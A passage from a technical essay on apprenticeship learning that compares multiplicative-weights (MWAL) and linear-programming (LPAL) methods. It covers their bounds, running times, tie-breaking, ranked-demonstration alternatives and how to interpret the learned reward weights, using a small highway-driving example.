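With γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1/3, the printed bound is about 16,800 rounds for 64 features and 33,700 for 4,096. The same increase in features multiplies Abbeel and Ng's k log k bound by more than 64. The logarithmic dependence gives no advantage when there are few features. For the two-feature driving problem and ε′ = 0.1, the bound is 7,800 rounds, while the Frank–Wolfe analysis of the projection method gives 5,000 steps for a Euclidean distance of 0.1.

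The constant in the printed bound is probably too small. In Syed's proof, the step that converts rescaled margins back to ordinary ones divides by 1 − γ but leaves out the factor of 4. Restoring that factor multiplies the required number of rounds by 16, but the number still grows with ln k in the same way.

The logarithm comes from the L1 norm and does not depend on the sign assumption. Doubling the features, as Syed and Schapire suggest, allows weights of either sign and only changes ln k to ln(2k + 1), which for 64 features is an increase from 4.16 to 4.86. The algorithm is therefore nearly as fast for a designer who knows none of the signs, though the designer loses any chance of a guaranteed improvement over the demonstrator.

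Syed's thesis also includes a simpler method for the L2 ball, which he calls the Blackwell algorithm. It sets the weights to μ_E minus the unweighted average of all the feature expectations so far and, like MWAL, returns a uniform mixture of the policies it has computed. It doesn't require a quadratic program, but it still takes on the order of k rounds, as in the Frank–Wolfe analysis of the projection method, and removing the factor k requires a different norm.

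### One linear program

MWAL calls a planner again and again because the matrix has too many columns to write down. Syed and colleagues avoid the columns altogether by describing a policy through its occupancy measure x, where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Their method, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning or LPAL, solves this problem:

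maximize B over x and B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ_{s,a} φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ for each feature i
- Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} x(s′, a) P(s | s′, a) for each state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state s and action a

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a in s′. The last two lines are the Bellman flow constraints, the balance and sign conditions that characterize occupancy measures.

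The sum in the first line is the policy's expectation for feature i, so the right-hand side is the margin for that feature. B can be no larger than any of the k margins, so maximizing B means choosing x to make the smallest margin as large as possible. The optimal B equals that smallest margin, which is the game value v*.

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_{a′} x(s, a′). This policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it does not involve drawing a policy at random at the start. In a state that the policy never reaches, the formula divides zero by zero, and any action can be chosen.

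The highway has one state, so the flow constraint requires x(A), …, x(F) to sum to 5. For the demonstrator that faulty sensors recorded at (4, 2), the solution is x(A) = 10/3 and x(C) = 5/3, with B = −⅓. The apprentice therefore picks style A with probability ⅔ and C with probability ⅓, independently at each step. For the fast demonstrator, several solutions achieve the optimal B of 0. The solver may return A or an equal mix of A and F, which copies the demonstrator. This is one reason LPAL and MWAL can return different policies.

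Only the first line depends on the simplex, and the flow constraints are the same for every weight set. To replace the adversary with constraints, we write B ≤ w·d for each corner of the weight set, which gives k constraints for the simplex and 2k for the L1 ball. The box has 2ᵏ corners, but adding k variables for the absolute values of the margins keeps its program linear and small. No finite list of linear constraints represents the L2 ball exactly. We can still minimize the Euclidean mismatch under the flow constraints, but this requires a quadratic program with a variable for every state-action pair.

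If each estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations is off by at most ε, the guarantee drops by at most 2ε. LPAL also requires the full transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use any planner that works in the environment.

### Running times

Syed and colleagues compared the methods on square grids modelled on Abbeel and Ng's. As before, each region has one feature, and the algorithms receive the exact feature expectations of an optimal demonstrator. The times below are the average number of seconds, over ten trials, before the apprentice reaches 95 per cent of the demonstrator's value. Value iteration and policy iteration are two standard planning methods. MWAL-Dual plans with a linear program in every round and averages the occupancy measures, so it returns a stationary policy.

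| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114 | 85 | 3,652 | 31 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 575 | 352 | 847 | 16 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |

LPAL was the fastest in every test, but its lead depends on the number of features. With 64 regions, it was 2.5 to 7 times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration. With 2,304 regions, where every cell of the 48 × 48 grid is its own region, it was 126 times as fast. LPAL took less time with 2,304 regions than with 576, and Syed and colleagues suggest that additional constraints often make a linear program easier to solve.

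MWAL's time rose by a factor of 40 when the number of regions rose by a factor of 36. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which applies only to the number of rounds. Each round must also compute k feature expectations, and Syed and colleagues' value-iteration version evaluates the policy once per feature. MWAL-Dual computes all k from a single occupancy measure, and its time rose by only 42 per cent. Most of MWAL-Dual's time is spent starting a general-purpose solver in every round. A better implementation would probably compute the occupancy measure once per round without a linear program, and would then slow down much less as features are added.

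The stopping rule makes the test easier than real use, because checking for 95 per cent of the demonstrator's value requires the true reward weights, which are known only in experiments. In practice, MWAL would run for a fixed number of rounds or until its bounds on the game value are close, and either could take much longer. The running times also depend on the hardware and software used, a desktop computer and a Matlab package from 2008.

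LPAL is the natural first choice for speed when the environment fits in memory and its transitions are known. The driving experiments in the same paper give a reason to prefer MWAL when the demonstrator is poor.

### Without a demonstrator

Both methods also work without recordings if the designer sets μ_E to zero. They then maximize the smallest feature expectation. MWAL needs no other change, and in LPAL the term μ_E,ᵢ disappears from the first line. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds has the same form, except that it has no term for the length of the recordings.

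The bound is now V(π) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is the largest value that a single policy can guarantee for every weight vector in the simplex. In the driving problem, C achieves v* = 3.

Setting μ_E to zero is equivalent to learning from a demonstrator whose feature expectations are all zero, which on the highway is D, the driver at a standstill. The algorithm can do far better than D only because the designer has specified that speed and safety are good. If the designer is unsure whether speed is good and adds a negated copy of it, the apprentice has to maximize the smallest of x, −x and y, where x and y are the speed and safety expectations. The best possible result is 0, which only D achieves, so the apprentice stops and blocks the lane. With a real demonstrator, the apprentice would copy that demonstrator's speed instead.

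### Solvers for larger environments

MWAL solves a planning problem in every round, and LPAL has a variable for every state-action pair. Later methods avoid both.

Shani and colleagues let both players take small steps. They use mirror descent, which moves in the direction that improves the current objective but penalizes distance from the current point. When relative entropy measures the distance, the step multiplies each entry by an exponential factor, as MWAL does with its weights. The policy player also uses this rule. In each state, it lowers the probability of actions with a high expected future cost and raises the others, so each round requires evaluating one policy instead of finding the best one. The method also learns the transitions as it runs, with a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

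Shani and colleagues' theorem bounds the total loss relative to the demonstrator over K episodes. One part of the bound grows with √K, so its average per episode goes to zero as K grows. The other part is proportional to K divided by the square root of the number of demonstrations, so more practice can't make up for too few demonstrations. The theorem covers costs between 0 and 1 that can differ for every step, state and action, so the set of allowed costs is a box. For the simplex, they say that relative entropy and exponential updates are the natural choice, but they don't work out that case.

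Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, work with the simplex itself, using costs instead of rewards. They start from LPAL's linear program and move its constraints into the objective, each with a multiplier. The resulting problem has three groups of unknowns: the occupancy measure, a value for each state, and the weights on the costs. To keep the problem manageable, they restrict the first two groups to combinations of a small number of chosen functions. They then update all three by stochastic mirror descent, using individual samples from a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action.

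After N iterations with m demonstrations, the loss relative to the demonstrator is at most the sum of a term of order 1/√N, a term of order 1/√m and an approximation error. The number of samples grows linearly with the number of chosen functions and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The approximation error depends on which functions are chosen, and running the algorithm longer doesn't remove it.

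*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the logarithm to a much longer list of possible rewards. It studies a program that learns to answer questions from examples of good answers, as in the fine-tuning of language models. Each question is a task with a single step, and the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates. Treating each candidate as a feature puts the true weights at a corner of the simplex. If the candidates are the versions of a reward model with N 32-bit parameters, there may be up to 2³²ᴺ of them, but the logarithm of that number is only proportional to N.

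A small example shows why copying the demonstrations can fail. Suppose there are two candidate rewards. Under one, only the answer 0 is correct, and under the other, both 0 and 1 are. The demonstrator always answers 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A learner that fits the likelihood of the recorded answers may choose the more permissive reward and answer 1 to a new question. A learner that puts weight on both candidates answers 0, because that is correct under either.

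Joshi and colleagues note that Syed and Schapire's method, adapted to this setting, needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with 1/ε². Their own algorithm goes through the data once and reduces the 1/ε² factor to 1/ε when the demonstrator is optimal. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses exponential weights, but it has no demonstrator, and the weights determine which of several known rewards the agent should practise next.

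## When the apprentice can beat the demonstrator

With weights in the L2 ball, matching keeps the apprentice's value within ε of the demonstrator's in both directions:

|V(apprentice) − V(demonstrator)| ≤ ε.

With weights in the simplex, the guarantee has a lower limit only:

V(apprentice) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε.

The first guarantee holds for weights of either sign. The second needs correct signs, but since v* is never negative, it is at least as strong as the lower bound in the first. A one-sided goal can be useful even without the v* term. Joshi and colleagues require only that a language model answer about as well as its demonstrator, without having to reproduce the demonstrator's mix of answers. The model can therefore do better than the demonstrator, but it isn't guaranteed to.

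### Picking from the max-margin list

The two-sided limit applies to the max-margin method's final mixture. For the list of unmixed policies, Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that at least one is at most ε worse than the demonstrator under the true weights. This guarantee sets no upper limit on how good that policy can be, so a person who picks from the list may well end up with a better driver than the demonstrator.

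For the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2), one run of the method produced the list F, B, D and the matching mixture ⅜F + ½B + ⅛D. Let speed have weight p and safety 1 − p. Then F has value 4p, B has value 4 − 3p, and the demonstrator has value 2 for every p. The larger of F's and B's values is lowest at p = 4/7, where both are about 2.29. So under any weights in the simplex, either F or B beats the demonstrator by at least about 0.29.

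Someone who doesn't know p can get the same gain by removing the standstill from the mixture, which leaves 3/7 F + 4/7 B, with feature expectations (2.29, 2.29). The last step of the method adds just enough standstill to this better policy to bring its feature expectations back down to (2, 2).

However, F has value 0 if only safety matters, so the safety of picking from the list depends on the judgement of whoever picks. The driving policies that Abbeel and Ng picked by inspection did not match the demonstrators exactly. Their "nasty" demonstrator, who tried to hit cars, had an average of 0.117 on the collision feature, and the policy they chose had 0.133, so the apprentice was slightly better by the demonstrator's own standard.

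Language models that return several answers offer a similar advantage. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, score a learner by the best of its k answers and the demonstrator by a single one. Suppose one of two possible answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner limited to one answer needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to tell from this slight bias which is right. A learner that returns both answers always includes the right one, so it scores far better than the demonstrator. Someone still has to recognise the good answer, as with Abbeel and Ng's list.

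### The game value as the smallest shortfall

For the mixed policy that MWAL returns, and for LPAL's stationary one, the guaranteed gain is v*. The minimax theorem gives it a second meaning. If the weights are fixed before the policy, the best response to w is an optimal policy for w, whose value we can call V*(w). Therefore

v* = min over w in W of [V*(w) − w·μ_E].

The bracketed term is the demonstrator's shortfall, the amount by which its value falls below the optimum when w is the true weight vector. The game value is the smallest shortfall over all weights in W, which is the shortfall under the reward most favorable to the demonstrator.

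The formula holds for any closed, bounded and convex weight set. In the L2 ball, w = 0 makes every policy optimal, so the smallest shortfall of any real demonstrator is 0. On the simplex it depends on the demonstrator:

| Speed weight | Best policy | Shortfall of (2, 2) | Shortfall of (4, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 2 | 3.5 |
| ⅓ | B or C | 1 | 1.33 |
| ½ | C | 1 | 0.75 |
| ⅔ | C or A | 1 | 0.17 |
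| 0.9 | A | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | A or F | 2 | 0 |

The mediocre demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at least 1 whatever the weights, so v* = 1. The fast demonstrator is optimal if only speed counts, so v* = 0, though it is 0.75 below the optimum with equal weights. The faulty-sensor estimate at (4, 2), which no policy can reach, has a "shortfall" of −0.33 at a speed weight of ⅔, matching the game value found earlier.

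### When improvement is certain

On the simplex, a policy's score is its smallest margin. So v* is positive exactly when some policy, possibly a mixed one, is strictly better than the demonstrator on every feature. Together with the shortfall formula, this means that for any demonstrator, either some policy beats it on every feature or the demonstrator is already optimal under some nonnegative weights.

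This condition is hard to meet. If the demonstrator is unbeatable on even one feature, v* = 0, no matter how badly the demonstrator does on the others. The more features the designer lists, the more chances the demonstrator has to be unbeatable on one of them.

Some sets of features rule out any improvement, as the five lane-position features did. The region features in the grid experiments do too, because any policy's margins add up to zero. If the smallest margin is zero, they all are. So the best simplex apprentice on these grids matches the demonstrator exactly, as the L2 apprentice does, even though the simplex doesn't allow negative weights.

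*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) applies a related condition to individual runs. Its "subdominance" measures how far a run is from beating a demonstrated run by some margin on every cost feature. If subdominance is zero, the run is acceptable under any cost function the method allows for the demonstrator. These functions combine the cost features with positive weights.

A designer who uses LPAL can check this condition because the solver returns the smallest margin as B. If the estimate of each demonstrator feature expectation is off by at most ε, B above ε means that the apprentice is better than the demonstrator on every feature.

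### Guaranteed and actual improvement

If the true weights lie in the simplex and the apprentice attains v* exactly, its advantage over the demonstrator is at least v* and at most the demonstrator's shortfall under the true weights. These two bounds can be far apart.

Against the mediocre demonstrator, C gains 1 on both features, so its advantage is 1 for all weights in the simplex. A would have gained 2 if only speed counted. Against the fast demonstrator, no advantage is guaranteed, but A matches the demonstrator's speed and gains 0.5 in safety, which gives it an advantage of 0.25 with equal weights.

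Syed and Schapire compared the projection method with MWAL in their simulator of a three-lane highway:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |

When the demonstrator drove badly, MWAL found a policy that did better on speed, collisions and staying on the road. This means v* was positive, so the theory predicted the improvement.

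By a rough calculation, the collision feature limited the size of v*. If the simulator made ten steps per second, like Abbeel and Ng's, the bad demonstrator was in contact with another car in 22 per cent of the steps. The collision feature is ½ without contact and 0 with it, so no policy could gain more than about 0.11 per step on collisions, whereas MWAL gained 0.25 on speed and 0.40 on staying on the road. To attain v*, a policy had to avoid all collisions, but it didn't need to go faster than medium speed.

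With the fast demonstrator, v* = 0, because nobody can drive faster than top speed. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would have satisfied the theorem, but MWAL also more than halved the collisions. It did not avoid all of them because that would have required slowing down. Syed explains that any slower policy would do worse than the demonstrator if speed were all that mattered.

### Three specialists

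In 2008, Syed and colleagues tested demonstrators that were each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The "fast" one drove at top speed, the "avoid" one never hit a car, and the "road" one never left the road. All three have v* = 0 because each is optimal when all the weight is on its best feature.

The experiment used two kinds of true reward. When only the demonstrator's speciality counted, both algorithms exactly equalled the demonstrator, with values of 10, 5 and 5 respectively. The table shows averages over 10,000 randomly drawn weight vectors.

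| Demonstrator | Its own value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both apprentices improved on every demonstrator, although the theorem guaranteed no gain. The worst-case weights are zero on every feature except the demonstrator's speciality, but random weights almost always give the other features some importance. An apprentice that matches the demonstrator on the speciality and improves on the other features therefore does better under nearly every random draw of the weights.

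The scale of these numbers is odd. The largest possible values are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two features. With weights drawn uniformly from the simplex, the average weight on each feature is ⅓, so no policy could average more than 20/3, or 6.67. The printed figures would make sense if the weights averaged about ½ each, which would raise the ceiling to 10. The scale doesn't affect the comparison, because value is linear in the weights. Averaging over many random weight vectors gives the value at the average vector, and multiplying that vector by a constant multiplies every entry in the table by the same factor.

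### Why LPAL gained less

MWAL's improvement over the demonstrator was between 2.6 and 3.6 times as large as LPAL's, although the two algorithms have the same guarantee. Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to how LPAL handles ties. When several policies are better than the demonstrator, LPAL doesn't choose well among them.

The fast demonstrator at (4, 0.5) shows how this happens. The smallest margin can be at most 0, and a policy attains this if its speed expectation is 4 and its safety expectation is at least 0.5. These policies are the mixtures of A and F that contain at least half A, ranging from an exact copy of the demonstrator to A itself. All of them have B = 0, so they are all optimal for the linear program.

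Which of the tied solutions is returned depends on the solver. A solver that moves from corner to corner will stop at one of the two ends, while one that moves through the interior usually stops between them. For this problem, the standard "analytic centre" is at about 79 per cent A. An interior solver would produce partial improvements like those in the 2008 table, but Syed and colleagues don't examine how their solver handled ties.

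MWAL, however, never includes F in its mixture, because its updates never reduce a weight to zero. A is as fast as F and safer, so A is the better policy whenever safety has positive weight. More generally, every policy in MWAL's mixture is a best response to strictly positive weights, so no other policy can do better on one feature without doing worse on another.

MWAL can also gain from a short run. After 100 rounds, the apprentice had traded some speed for safety because it had not yet converged. It was at (3.64, 1.72), which is worth 2.68 with equal weights, compared with 2.5 for A. This can't explain the 2008 results, where MWAL kept the full value of 10 on speed.

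### MWAL can break ties badly too

In the thesis, Syed gives a more precise account using lexicographic optimality. A lexicographically optimal policy has the largest possible smallest margin. Among policies that achieve this, it has the largest possible second-smallest margin, and so on through the features. Game theorists use this criterion to choose a strategy that does as well as possible if the opponent makes a mistake. In apprenticeship learning, the opponent makes a mistake when the true weights are not the worst case.

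Against the fast demonstrator, the lexicographically optimal policy is A, with margins 0 and 0.5. Syed proves that multiplicative weights with small enough steps eventually settles on the lexicographically optimal policy if that policy's margins are all different. The run of 100 rounds settled on A. Syed suggests that this tendency explains why MWAL outperforms LPAL, but calls the explanation speculative.

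The condition on the margins matters. Syed constructs a family of games in which multiplicative weights choose badly, and one member of it has these margins:

| Policy | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An equal mixture of P and Q has margins (0.5, 0.5, 1). An equal mixture of R and S has margins (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so its smallest margin is the same, but its margin on feature 3 is half a unit lower. The multiplicative weights algorithm ends up using R and S almost exclusively. At first, the planner returns P and Q, whose large margins on feature 3 drive that feature's weight down very quickly. The weights on features 1 and 2 stay close but are rarely equal, and the planner soon gains more from the slightly heavier of the two than from feature 3. Each policy it returns is a best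 response to positive weights, yet their average is worse than the mixture of P and Q.

Bad tie-breaking also makes the result sensitive to units. If features 1 and 2 are multiplied by 1.5, the P–Q mixture has a smallest margin of 0.75 and the R–S mixture still has 0.5, so the R–S mixture is no longer max-min optimal. Syed proves that a lexicographically optimal policy stays max-min optimal under such a change if the features with the smallest margin share the same new scale and their common margin is still the smallest.

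### A second stage for LPAL

A designer who prefers LPAL for its speed can fix the tie-breaking with a second linear program. The first program finds v*. The second keeps the flow constraints, requires every margin to be at least v*, and maximizes the sum of the margins. Against the fast demonstrator, the second program maximizes x + y subject to x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 0.5, and the only solution is A.

In practice, the second program should allow a numerical tolerance, since rounding errors in v* could otherwise make it infeasible. The tolerance should be tiny, because optimizing the second objective will use all of it. For example, if the margins may fall 0.1 below v*, the solution moves from A at (4, 1) to (3.9, 1.2).

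Maximizing the sum treats the features as equally important once the guarantee is met. A designer with a better guess of the weights can use it instead, and a bad guess won't reduce the guaranteed gain. To find a full lexicographic solution, Syed describes a procedure by Miltersen and Sørensen that solves a sequence of linear programs, each raising the next-smallest margin while holding the earlier ones fixed. On the game matrix, this procedure would need a column for every deterministic policy. LPAL's occupancy measures keep the programs small, so a few extra solves should take little computation compared with running MWAL.

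We can also do everything in one step by maximizing B plus a small multiple η of the sum of the margins. For the fast demonstrator, any η between 0 and 1 gives A. With two features and η = 0.1, this is equivalent to assuming that each weight is at least 1/12, which rules out a weight of zero on safety.

### Does the gain come from the demonstrations?

A serious objection is that the apprentice may not be learning from the demonstrator at all. In the 2007 experiment, MWAL produced the same result from the bad demonstrator as from no demonstrator, and in the small driving problem C is the solution with either the mediocre demonstrator or none. The improvement seems to come entirely from the designer, who specified that speed is good and collisions are bad.

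The objection is right about guaranteed gains. Adding a negated copy of even one feature removes them, and Syed concludes that an apprentice can be expected to do better than the demonstrator only if the designer supplies some features with known signs. A wrong sign can turn the gain into a loss. The apprentice also needs a planner with an accurate model of the environment, since labeling collisions as bad doesn't show how to avoid them.

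The 2007 comparison also favored MWAL, which was given the signs of all three features. The projection method had to allow for either sign, and under that weaker assumption, copying the bad driver faithfully was the correct result. A fairer test would have given both methods the same information, for example by restricting the L2 weights to nonnegative values, or would have let a person pick from the projection method's list.

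But the demonstrations show how to trade the features off, which the signs alone cannot. Suppose a third demonstrator is at (3, 1). This demonstrator is as far from good driving as the mediocre one if speed and safety count equally, but prefers speed. The simplex apprentice adds the same amount to both features until it reaches the edge of the polytope, at (3.67, 1.67). The guaranteed gain is 0.67, and the policy is ⅔A + ⅓C instead of C. A demonstrator at (1, 3) would lead to (1.67, 3.67), which is much more careful.

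The demonstrations also protect against a loss. Without data from the fast demonstrator, the apprentice would choose C, which has a value of 3 if only speed counts, compared with the demonstrator's 4. With the data, it chooses a policy that gives up no speed. This protection is the method's main benefit when the demonstrator is good, though the designer's signs also bring improvements elsewhere without making anything else worse. If the demonstrator is bad, most of the benefit comes from the signs. I expect most practical cases to lie between these two, so the objection is a reason to check the signs carefully but not to discard the demonstrations.

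### Ranked demonstrations as an alternative

An apprentice can also beat the demonstrator by learning from data which behaviour is better. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out that Syed and Schapire's approach needs hand-crafted linear features with known signs and must solve a planning problem repeatedly. Their own work builds on Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best to train a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. The network is trained to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes this reward, which may produce better behaviour than any of the demonstrations.

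With known linear features, every comparison restricts the weights. Suppose someone ranks drive A above F and F above D. The first comparison implies w·(0, 1) > 0, so the weight on safety is positive. The second implies w·(4, 0) > 0, so the weight on speed is positive. Ranking three drives therefore gives the signs of both weights, which the simplex constraint assumes.

Brown and colleagues also show that the apprentice is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall under the true reward exceeds 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the learned reward, plus a term for imperfect planning. With γ = 0.8, perfect planning and a shortfall of 1, this condition holds if the largest error is less than 0.1 per step. The simplex guarantee requires a shortfall under every weight vector, but doesn't depend on learning the reward accurately.

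D-REX creates a ranking when none is available. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This replaces the designer's knowledge of signs with an assumption about noise, which can also mislead. In the driving problem, choosing among all five styles at random gives feature expectations of (2.4, 1.6), so adding noise to the fast demonstrator lowers speed but raises safety. A linear reward fitted to these rankings would give safety a negative weight and lead the apprentice to F. With equal true weights, the demonstrator has value 2.25, while random driving and F both have value 2. The apprentice would therefore do worse than the demonstrator even though noise makes the driving worse, as D-REX assumes. For a driver who deliberately hits cars, noise would probably improve the driving, and the ranking would be reversed.

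Recent papers still use ranking to learn rewards. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses T-REX to learn rewards for language-model agents, and *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons between trajectories to train general-purpose reward models for robots. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX and D-REX for keeping the learned reward fixed, because the agent may reach states that the demonstrations never covered. Its method keeps updating the scoring model with new data during training.

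Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the ranking algorithm doesn't apply when demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks. Syed and colleagues' fast, avoid and road drivers come close to this case, because the unknown weights determine which driver is best. MWAL improved on each of them separately, without needing a ranking.

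## Which reward weights come out and what they can be used for

Every method described so far computes reward weights on the way to a policy. A designer may want to read these weights as the demonstrator's preferences, or use them to plan on another road. The game's minimax weights are a natural candidate. They give the most charitable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour that the weight set allows, because the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal is smallest under them. That smallest shortfall is the value of the game.

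### Weights from the L2 ball

If some policy can match the demonstrator, the smallest shortfall in the L2 ball is 0. The minimax weights are then exactly those under which the demonstrator is optimal. The zero vector always qualifies, and which other weights qualify depends on where the demonstrator lies in the pentagon of reachable feature expectations.

| Demonstrator | Position | Minimax weights in the L2 ball |
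|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), mediocre | inside | (0, 0) only |
| (4, 0.5), fast | on the right-hand edge | (t, 0) for any t from 0 to 1 |
| (3, 3), driving as C | at a corner | (0, 0) and all directions from (2, 1) to (1, 2) |
| (4, 2), faulty sensors | outside | (0.89, 0.45) only |

No nonzero weights make the mediocre demonstrator optimal. Its point is inside the polytope, so it can always move a little in the direction of the weights without leaving the polytope, and that move raises the value.

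Fixing the length of the weights at 1 rules out the zero vector but still doesn't give a single answer. The mediocre demonstrator then falls short by at least 1.34, its distance to the nearest side of the pentagon. Two sides are equally near, so two vectors attain this minimum, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), one favouring speed and the other safety. Halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), the shortfall is slightly larger (1.41).

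In practice the algorithm stops with whatever weights it computed last. In the projection method, these are the remaining mismatch between the demonstrator and the current mixture. For the mediocre demonstrator and a tolerance of 0.1, they depend on the starting policy:

| Start | Last weights given to the planner | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| A | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
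| F | (−0.32, −0.24) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Interpreted as preferences, the weights in the first row describe a driver who likes both speed and safety, and those in the other two describe a driver who dislikes both, even though the demonstrator is the same in all three. When the method starts from A, its mixture reaches (2.5, 2.5), which is faster and safer than the demonstrator, so both weights turn negative, which brings the mixture back down toward the demonstrator's values.

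For a demonstrator on the boundary, the direction of the weights can be informative. When the method starts from D and learns from the fast demonstrator, the scaled weights are (0.99, 0.12) once the distance has fallen to 0.060, and (0.99, −0.12) one step later. The safety weight keeps changing sign, but it shrinks along with the distance, so the direction approaches (1, 0), and the fast demonstrator is optimal under those weights.

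If the demonstrator does something the apprentice cannot reproduce, the weights settle on that. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn to. The weights may then reward stars, because stars tell the two players apart. A program trained on this reward may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The post therefore prefers the less loaded word "classifier" to "reward function". It suggests that the human inspect the weights, stop collecting stars, and let the algorithm learn again.

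### Weights from the simplex

On the simplex, the mediocre demonstrator's shortfall is 1 for every speed weight from ⅓ to ⅔, so all of these are minimax weights. For the fast demonstrator, the only minimax weight vector is (1, 0).

The apprentice, A, is safer than the fast demonstrator even though the weight on safety is zero. But a designer who discards the policy and plans again with the weights (1, 0) may get F instead, which is as fast as A but less safe than the demonstrator.

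The best apprentice is always optimal under the minimax weights, but other policies may be too. For the demonstrator at (3, 1), who prefers speed, the only minimax weights are (⅔, ⅓), under which A and C both have value 3. The simplex apprentice is ⅔A + ⅓C, which gains 0.67 on each feature. A planner given only the weights could return A, which gains nothing in safety, or C, which gains nothing in speed. So in the original environment, keeping the policy is better than rebuilding it from the weights.

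The game value indicates how much to trust the weights. On the simplex, a perfect driver who always drives as C has the same minimax weights as the mediocre demonstrator, with a speed weight anywhere from ⅓ to ⅔. The perfect driver's shortfall is zero across this range, and weights outside it would contradict the assumption that the driver is optimal. For the mediocre demonstrator, the shortfall is 1 inside the range and 1.1 at a speed weight of 0.3. No weights in the simplex explain this driver well, and the best ones are only slightly better than those just outside the range.

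The multiplicative-weights algorithm, MWAL, approaches the minimax weights slowly. The shortfall under its weights, averaged over all rounds, exceeds the game value by at most the average regret. In the 100-round run against the fast demonstrator, the speed weight averaged 0.65, still far from the minimax value of 1. Against the mediocre demonstrator, the weights come out as (½, ½) only because they start there.

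### Why many simplex weights are zero

The linear program in LPAL gives the minimax weights directly. Syed and colleagues do not write out its dual, but the derivation is short. Attach a multiplier wᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint that B is at most the margin of feature i, and a multiplier v(s) to the flow constraint of each state s. Adding the multiplied constraints to the objective gives

B(1 − Σᵢ wᵢ) + Σ_{s,a} x(s, a)[w·φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)] + Σ_s α(s)v(s) − w·μ_E.

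B can be any number, so this expression has a finite maximum only if the weights sum to 1. The visit counts x(s, a) can be any nonnegative numbers, so every bracket must be zero or negative. What remains is the dual problem:

minimize Σ_s α(s)v(s) − w·μ_E over w and v, subject to

- v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for each state s and action a
- wᵢ ≥ 0 for each feature i, and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

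For fixed w, the smallest v that the first constraint allows is the optimal value of each state. With this v, the objective is the demonstrator's shortfall under w. The multipliers on the feature constraints are therefore the minimax weights. Linear-programming solvers usually report them as "dual values" or "shadow prices".

At the optimum, each multiplier times the slack in its constraint is zero:

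wᵢ(dᵢ − v*) = 0 for each feature i.

So only features with the smallest margin can have positive weight. This holds for every pairing of an optimal policy with minimax weights, so if any optimal policy has a larger margin on a feature, that feature's weight must be zero. An exact copy of the fast demonstrator has a margin of 0 on both features, which would allow a positive weight on safety. But policy A is also optimal and has a margin of 0.5 on safety, so the weight on safety must be zero.

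A zero weight thus means that the apprentice can gain more than the guaranteed minimum on that feature, not that the demonstrator ignores the feature or that it is unimportant. Syed and Schapire's "bad" driver, who tried to hit other cars, is an extreme case. The apprentice's smallest gain over this driver was on collisions, so the minimax solution must put all the weight on avoiding collisions. The driver falls least short of the apprentice under this weighting, even though it rewards only avoiding the cars the driver was trying to hit.

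The weights also depend on the features' units. Multiplying the safety feature by 10 reduces the mediocre demonstrator's range of minimax weights to the single vector (0.95, 0.05). In the original units, this vector gives speed only twice the weight of safety, so it does not show near-indifference to safety.

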